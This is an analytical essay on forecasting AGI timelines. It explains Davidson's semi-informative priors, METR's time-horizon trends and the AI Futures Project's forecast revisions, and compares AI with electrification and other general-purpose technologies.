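With one virtual success, a forecaster who wants a first-trial probability of f must add 1/f − 1 virtual failures, so that successes make up a share f of her imaginary record. For f = 1/300 that means 299 virtual failures. After N real failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (1/f − 1 + N)/(1/f + N). Multiplying n such terms cancels as before, and the result is:

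P(success in the next n trials after N failures) = n / (1/f − 1 + N + n)

Davidson's preferred f is about 1/300, so his forecast for 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. It would be 9% with f = 1/100 and 1.5% with f = 1/1000.

Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the yearly chance of AGI from 1/2 to 1/66. With f = 1/300, they cut it only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the search to take centuries learns little from 64 years without success. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving soon. Under the formula, a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

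The number of virtual successes matters less. If it is v, and f is the chance of success on the first trial, then the chance of success on the next trial after N failures is 1/(1/f + N/v). If f is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 with v = 1, to 1/600 with v = 0.1, and only to 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson finds the fall to 1/600 too large, since fifty failures are not surprising when each year had a 1% chance, and he prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With f = 1/300, changing v from 0.5 to 1 changes his forecast for 2036 by less than one percentage point.

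### When the start date matters

The same formula works for the ten years from the end of 2026, assuming AGI in Davidson's sense does not yet exist. There have been 70 years of failure since 1956, 14 since 2012 and 8 since 2018.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 (AI) | Counting from 2012 (deep learning) | Counting from 2018 (LLMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 53% |
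| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |

With Laplace's rule, counting failures from the start of LLMs instead of the start of AI as a whole more than quadruples the forecast. With f = 1/300, it adds about half a percentage point. The start date changes only N, the number of real failures, which the formula adds to the 1/f − 1 virtual failures assumed in the prior. Laplace's rule assumes one virtual failure, so the forecast depends heavily on whether there were 8 real failures or 70. With f = 1/300, there are 299 virtual failures, so 62 more or fewer real ones make little difference.

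The crude rule therefore created part of the disagreement over start dates. But a forecaster who restarts the count in 2012 should also reconsider f, because the first-trial probability now describes the first year of deep learning. Keeping it at 1/300 assumes that AGI seemed as unlikely in 2012 as it had in 1956. If she restarts the count because deep learning made success more likely, she should raise f as well. Moving from f = 1/300 and a 1956 start to f = 1/50 and a 2012 start raises her forecast from 2.6% to 13.7%, and most of the increase comes from the change in f.

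The start date could also be 5000 BC, if trying to automate one's work counts as trying to build AGI. With f = 1/50, this would reduce Davidson's forecast for 2036 from 12% to 0.23%, but it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year today. When Davidson weights past years by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, his forecast for 2036 is then about 3%, compared with 4% when he counts from 1956.

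### What four reference classes imply for f

Since f matters most, Davidson tried to estimate it from history. He took four reference classes, asked what each implied about f, and judged how relevant each was to AGI.

He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. To account for the failed fields missing from this list, his cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within a century, or f = 1/300. An optimist might expect a 50% chance within fifty years, or f = 1/50. He thinks it would be unreasonable to give such a field less than about a 3% chance in a century, so f should be above 1/3000.

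The next most relevant reference class is technologies that transformed work and society. AGI cannot be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technology of any kind, so the historical frequency of such technologies sets an upper limit on AGI's annual probability. Davidson assumes that there have been two and that the chance in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives a limit of 1/130. He warns that history may contain no development with an impact comparable to AGI's, which would leave the class empty.

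Davidson checks the method against the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, supposing that ten of them were potentially transformative. A forecaster who gave each of the ten a high f would predict several technological revolutions per decade. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 successes in ten years, and infers that f should be below 1/100. A stricter version, with fewer than 0.25 expected successes, lowers the limit to 1/300.

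He ranks notable mathematical conjectures last, although they have the best data, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research.

| Reference class | What it implies for f | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000; about 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
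| Technology that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Ambitious technologies under development in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter version | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson combined these figures without a formula and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 or perhaps a little more as his best single value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction.

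How a forecaster interprets a reference class matters at least as much here as which class she picks. The most relevant class supports figures from 1/3000 to 1/50, which correspond to a 0.5% to 12% chance of AGI by 2036. The figures from the other three classes all lie between 1/300 and 1/100, which give a narrower range of 4% to 9%. Two people who both compare AGI with major scientific projects can therefore disagree more than two people who choose different classes, depending on how much each allows for failed projects that are missing from the historical record.

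### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Under this definition, each 1% increase is assumed to have the same chance of producing AGI, and a field that grows at a steady percentage rate completes the same number of trials every year.

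He set the new first-trial probability so that a typical field would get the same forecast as before. He used a typical growth rate of 4.3% a year, the average for the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014, and a rate of about 11% for AI, based on the growth in published papers. At that rate, each year brings roughly 2.5 times as many 1% increases as in a typical field, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, double the calendar-year figure.

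Assuming faster growth in the field raises the forecast only up to a limit, because it adds past failures as well as future chances. If the growth rate is constant, the forecast for 2036 cannot exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, however high that rate is.

Davidson's other unit was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI system. To set f, he needed to convert between computing and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total research effort had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

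The result then depends on how much more computing developers will buy. Davidson estimated that the price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020 and would fall another hundredfold by 2036. The most expensive training run he knew of, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the largest run that year cost $100 million, and at 13% if it cost $100 billion. Adding estimates based on the computing done by brains and by evolution brought his central figure for this unit to 15%.

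Measuring attempts in computing gives the highest forecasts because training runs were growing so quickly when Davidson wrote. Computing is a better unit than years if it is what drives progress towards AGI, which Davidson called an interesting hypothesis. He gave the three units equal weight.

### The 1%, 8% and 18% estimates

Davidson's final estimates combine several versions of the model. Each version starts with a weight, and versions that made AGI likely by 2020 lose weight because it did not happen. For example, if a forecaster begins with equal confidence in f = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, her confidence in 1/10 should have fallen from a third to about 7% by 2020. Davidson also gave some probability to AGI never being possible to build, and this probability grows with each year of failure.

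| Input | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
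| Yearly growth of research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The low and high estimates are extreme because every choice in each column pushes the result the same way. Davidson set the weights by intuition and published a tool that lets readers enter their own. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, mainly because fewer years would remain in which it could happen.

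Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, puts the date by which the model gives AGI a 50% chance later than 2100. The guide also gives Davidson's first-trial probability, f, as 4%, but his value for f is about a third of one per cent. The 4% figure is his forecast for AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as a trial. Using 4% for f would raise that forecast to about 15%.

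### Objections to the model

Several academics reviewed Davidson's report before Open Philanthropy published it. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. Readers of the report need to find its assumptions because the algebra is simple and nearly all the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it.

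Another reviewer objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. A person may give heads a 50% chance because she knows a coin is fair, or because she has no idea how it is weighted, and the number is the same either way. The reviewer preferred using a set of probabilities, with a degree of confidence in each, and paying more attention to possibilities nobody had thought of. The reviewer suspected that ten clever people asked to list what might affect AGI would come up with factors that the report had left out.

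Davidson accepted that merging the probabilities suits only people who want to maximise their expected gain, and he gave an example in which a different goal leads to a different choice. Suppose a funder takes five views equally seriously and only one implies that AGI is near. Paying for safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while keeping the money is worth 1 either way. Paying is worth 0.6 on average, so a funder who maximises expected gain keeps the money. But if AGI is near, keeping the money leaves her 2 worse off than paying would have, while the most she can lose by paying is 1. A funder who wants to limit her worst regret therefore pays.

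The most basic objection is that research is not a series of independent attempts. Nobody in 1957 had a real chance of building AGI, and each year's work builds on the last. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to the philosopher Alan Hájek, who reviewed the report with Jeremy Strasser. Another critic thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that affects every later forecast.

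Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and gives three answers. First, a forecaster who thinks the first ten years were hopeless can start counting in 1966. Second, she can treat AGI as several separate achievements that must all be completed. With the chance of success in the first hundred years held fixed, requiring two achievements instead of one raised Davidson's calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because requiring more achievements moves probability from the early years to later ones. Third, the imaginary trials are unnecessary, because a forecaster can state directly how likely AGI is to need any given amount of effort. He argues that other reasonable ways of spreading that probability would change the result by no more than a factor of two.

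The second answer works only if the forecaster does not know how many achievements remain. Under Laplace's rule, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 if one achievement is missing. The chance falls to 4% if she knows that two independent achievements are missing, and to 0.8% if she knows that three are. Davidson deliberately excludes such knowledge. He asks what a person should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

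That restriction keeps the forecast free of disputes about particular AI systems, but leaves out what many people would consider the best evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving it out made his near-term forecasts too high, since AI systems were still far from human performance at tasks such as writing a novel or doing scientific research. The gap has narrowed a great deal since then, at least in mathematics, so accounting for current systems should now lower the forecasts by less, and may even raise them.

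### Testing the rate for mathematical conjectures

Davidson's rate of 1/170 is the easiest of his figures to test, because conjectures are numerous and people record when they are solved. It comes from *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, for which AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, noted when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The share still unsolved fell along a smooth curve, with half resolved after about a hundred years. The curve's shape means that a conjecture's chance of being solved in the next year stays the same however long it has been open. A forecaster needs that constant chance to treat each year as a trial. AI Impacts warned that the data were probably biased, since the list contains only conjectures that people still remember.

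The rate then rose abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems. At the earlier rate of 1/170 per problem per year, a hundred problems should produce about 0.3 solutions in six months, less than a hundredth of the actual number.

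AI Impacts took conjectures from Wikipedia, while djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Heavily discussed problems may attract more effort or be unusually hard. But djbinder also counted solutions from earlier years and found fewer between 1992 and 2025 combined than in those six months. The earlier average was therefore below one a year per hundred problems, which is consistent with the roughly 0.6 that Davidson's rate predicts. The old base rate seems to have held for decades on a different list of problems. Within that list, the pace of solutions then rose at least seventyfold.

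*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a similar jump on a third set of problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a single model. About 63% of the results, or roughly 234, were full solutions. At a rate of 1/170 a year, mathematicians would need about ten years to solve that many of the 4,000. The model typically used about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had announced a 45% success rate shortly before, compared with 9% here even counting partial results, so the rate still depends heavily on which problems are included in the class.

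Some apparent changes in a base rate come from record-keeping. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public website during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but the site's contributors had only just found or checked the proofs. Late updates could not explain the 2026 figures, which include new proofs of problems as closely watched as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. At the end of 2025, Laplace's rule gave the Riemann hypothesis a 1/168 chance of being settled in the following year, almost exactly Davidson's rate for conjectures in general.

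Counting effort instead of years could make the old rate fit the jump, but predicting the jump this way would have required first predicting how good AI would become at mathematics. If an ordinary year of mathematical work gives each problem a 1/170 chance of being solved, solving 32 of 100 takes about 65 such years. For the rate to hold, AI must have done about 65 years of ordinary work in six months, which may be a fair description of what happened.

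Adding the new data to the old does not fix the forecast either. Pooling the six months with the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 gives a yearly rate of at most about 1/55, which is too high for the earlier period and far too low for the recent one. With 68 problems left, the pooled rate predicts about 0.6 solutions in the next six months, compared with about 22 if the recent pace continues. The remaining problems are probably harder, so 22 may be too many, although better models could offset that. The old record helps little in choosing a figure between the two, because nearly all of it comes from people working without AI that could do research.

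This has little direct effect on Davidson's estimate of f, since he gave conjectures the least weight and his range would be the same without them. It matters more for the assumption that every year, or every unit of effort, has the same chance of success. Mathematicians could see the change because problems began to be solved in large numbers. A count of years without AGI would not reveal even a hundredfold rise in the yearly chance, since the count contains only failures until AGI arrives.

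## Choosing which recent trend to extend

A forecaster can measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against time and extend the line, instead of counting years without AGI. She still has to choose a reference class by deciding which systems, measure and years to include.

The choice of which systems to include can create an acceleration by itself. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic was growing tenfold. If a company with revenue of 9 triples every year and a company with revenue of 1 grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. The combined growth rate rises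 from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.9-fold, even though each company grows at a constant rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes successfully half the time. The model itself usually takes much less time than the human.

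METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it estimates the length. An AI agent (a model connected to tools) then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

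METR next fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Actual results are less tidy. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

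METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale that gives every doubling the same height, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, this exponential trend fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on a finite date. METR decided against an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. Without one, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

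Extending the straight line means assuming that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty, which may not be right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which gives some support for extending the line from there.

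### Seven months or four

Bloom and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The trend depends on which tasks are included as well as which years. METR (2026) recalculated it in January 2026 using a larger set with more long tasks, and compared the results with those from the old set.

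| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Changing the tasks cut the recent doubling time by a fifth but did not change the long-run doubling time. With the old tasks, the confidence interval for the recent doubling time was 129 to 211 days, which included the long-run figure, so the speed-up could have been noise. The new tasks greatly strengthened the evidence for a speed-up, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

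METR's newest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), covers abilities that bear on AI research and development (R&D). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks far longer than the original ones. It also says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. That is close to the rate since 2023, whereas METR first published a doubling time of seven months.

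Uncertainty about how long tasks take people seems to affect the doubling time very little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

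### From 12 hours to a month of work

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. This is a convenient starting point because it is below 16 hours, above which METR considers results with its January tasks unreliable. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Reaching a horizon that long would take log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings, which is 27 months at seven months per doubling and 15 months at four.

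| 50% horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Date at seven months each | Date at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | September 2026 | June 2026 |
| 48 hours | 2 | April 2027 | October 2026 |
| 96 hours | 3 | November 2027 | February 2027 |
| 167 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |

The two rates give dates for reaching a month-long horizon that are about eleven months apart. For December 2026, they imply horizons of about 32 and 68 hours, both far beyond what the January tasks could measure. If the starting horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the date for reaching a month-long horizon would move by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

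Requiring a higher success rate has a similar effect. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. It must double 5.8 times to reach a month of work, which would happen in March 2028 at the faster rate and about September 2029 at the slower one. Moving from 50% to 80% success therefore delays the faster forecast by ten months, almost as much as switching to the slower trend would. Forecasters who agree on the doubling time can still predict very different dates if they require different success rates.

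### The case for each window

A long window contains more models, so a few unusual releases affect it less. METR's first estimate of the pace since 2024 rested on only six models. Luck probably contributed to any stretch that a forecaster picks because it looks fast, so the forecaster should expect reversion to the mean and a slower stretch next. The pace might also fall because developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing power.

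Reinforcement learning is also the main argument for the short window. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and most of METR's tasks can be checked this way. If the new training method changed how quickly effort lengthens time horizons, the models of 2019 to 2023 belong to a different series. The same argument is used for restarting a count of failures in 2012 because of deep learning, but here the forecaster can check the new rate within months.

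The early checks favoured the faster rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. The later model would have a horizon of 6.4 hours if horizons doubled every seven months and 7.7 hours if they doubled every four, but METR estimated about 12. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single pair of models and each horizon estimate has errors. But both horizons were well past the 30-minute mark, so the easy stretch that Fithian found cannot explain the jump.

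In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the forecasts he made then. It was unclear at the time whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between it and the older one. AI kept to the faster trend, and several of his forecasts were too slow. He adds that he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

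The error from averaging two trends grows with time. Averaging doubling times of seven and four months gives 5.5 months. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, doubling every four months gives 38-fold growth and doubling every 5.5 months gives 14-fold, so the averaged forecast ends up too low by a factor of 2.7. If the older seven-month trend had returned, growth would have been 8-fold and the averaged forecast would have been too high.

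Todd's mistake is clearer in hindsight than it was in early 2025, when there was little evidence of a lasting change. But averaging the two trends also hid his uncertainty about which would continue. A forecaster who thinks each is equally likely to continue should expect either 8-fold or 38-fold growth, not the 14-fold growth that the average gives. Keeping both forecasts and shifting weight between them as new models arrive would work better. Todd says he had corrected the problem by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

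### How the AI Futures Project used the trend

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, began 2026 with a doubling time of 5.5 months, midway between the two trends. The main milestone it forecast was an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the doubling time to 4 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 months in Lifland's. It cited METR's January recalculation, new models that had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters' own further analysis. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

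Besides changing his doubling time, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, this change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. After both men had moved to similar doubling times, their medians were still two years apart.

By August the group was dissatisfied with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doubling time itself will shrink as AI improves, and this assumption can change the forecast date enormously. The group added two other measures, AI company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and came to prefer the second. If AI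 makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the group estimates how quickly this gain doubles. Its forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

### What software tasks leave out

A 167-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a month of an employee's job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and criteria that a program can check. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An experienced employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner. The work must also form a single connected task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

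METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that no model tested at the time had passed 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon one-tenth as long would be 3.3 doublings behind, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

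The November update included work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results matter for forecasts of AGI because choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it is hard to reward a model for a choice that may take years to prove right. A single round of tests measures judgment at only one point in time, so these results do not show whether it is improving.

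Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking time horizons alongside other indicators, such as private benchmarks and researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also suggest that planners reconsider any assumption of long timelines once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. At either rate, METR's 50% horizon reaches that length in 2027 or 2028.

### Has AI research at Anthropic sped up again?

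METR also looked for a more recent change of pace at Anthropic, studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees between mid-August and late October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress was already fast for most of that earlier period, so this would be another acceleration after the one in the time horizons.

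The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The choice of systems therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent acceleration.

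METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has sped up, weaker evidence of how much, and still weaker evidence of whether the whole field has sped up too.

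The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts sharply within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure is close to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, the share of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The group concluded that its model had projected progress that was too slow. But such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt the measurement, particularly since METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

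All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group extended several series, with different results:

| What the group extended | Superhuman AI Researcher |
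|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Reported speed-up of staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates span well over a year, even though the same people produced them in the same week for the same target. None of the series is long. If the speed-up since October 2025 is temporary, all the dates could be too early, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

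Most of these methods do not assume that progress will keep accelerating. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. At a constant 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain 58 points in two years. If the yearly gain instead doubled each year, they would gain 58 points in the first year and 116 in the second, three times as much in total.

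The gains will compound only if better models do more research and that research produces still better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that such shortages would hold research back. But Davidson always thought it more plausible that the limit would come later, when AI can propose far more experiments than a company has the computers to run.

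## Comparing AI with electricity, brains and economic revolutions

METR's record of AI ability goes back only to 2019, so forecasters who want a longer record have to use one from outside AI. They most often compare AI with electricity and similar technologies, the farming and industrial revolutions, the brains that evolution produced, or the arrival of a more intelligent species. Only the comparison with brains gives a date for AGI, though writers sometimes treat all four as rival forecasts of it. Electricity is evidence about how soon a new technology changes the economy, the economic revolutions are evidence about how fast output could grow, and the arrival of a more intelligent species is evidence about whether people would stay in control.

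### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Economists call a technology general-purpose when many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions and new ways of working. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add AI to the list. They distinguish four stages: inventing methods such as LLMs, building products, people deciding to use those products, and reorganising work as a result. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if AI's abilities improve quickly. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as the analogy.

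Electrification was slow. Thomas Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but around 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economist Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power in the United States rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. It also reports that manufacturing productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

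The delay came largely from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned overhead shafts and belts that drove all the machines. At first, owners often added electric motors to this system, with each motor driving a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey plants and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a serviceable factory to get these benefits, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

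David and Wright attribute the surge to rising wages as well as technology. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to reorganise. The forty-year gap between the light bulb and the productivity surge therefore reflects a war and a change in immigration law as well as the nature of electricity.

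Other technologies took different lengths of time. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought gains in Britain only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine, because the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives nearly fifty years for steam in the United States. Computing took less time to raise productivity than early steam did, so a forecaster could use the average delay or assume that delays are shrinking. She also has to choose a starting point again. A forty-year delay ends in 2052 if she counts from 2012, in 2058 if she counts from 2018, and in 1996 if she counts from 1956.

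It is also unclear which technologies belong in the class. David and Wright mention a list that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet and includes the factory system and mass production. They doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

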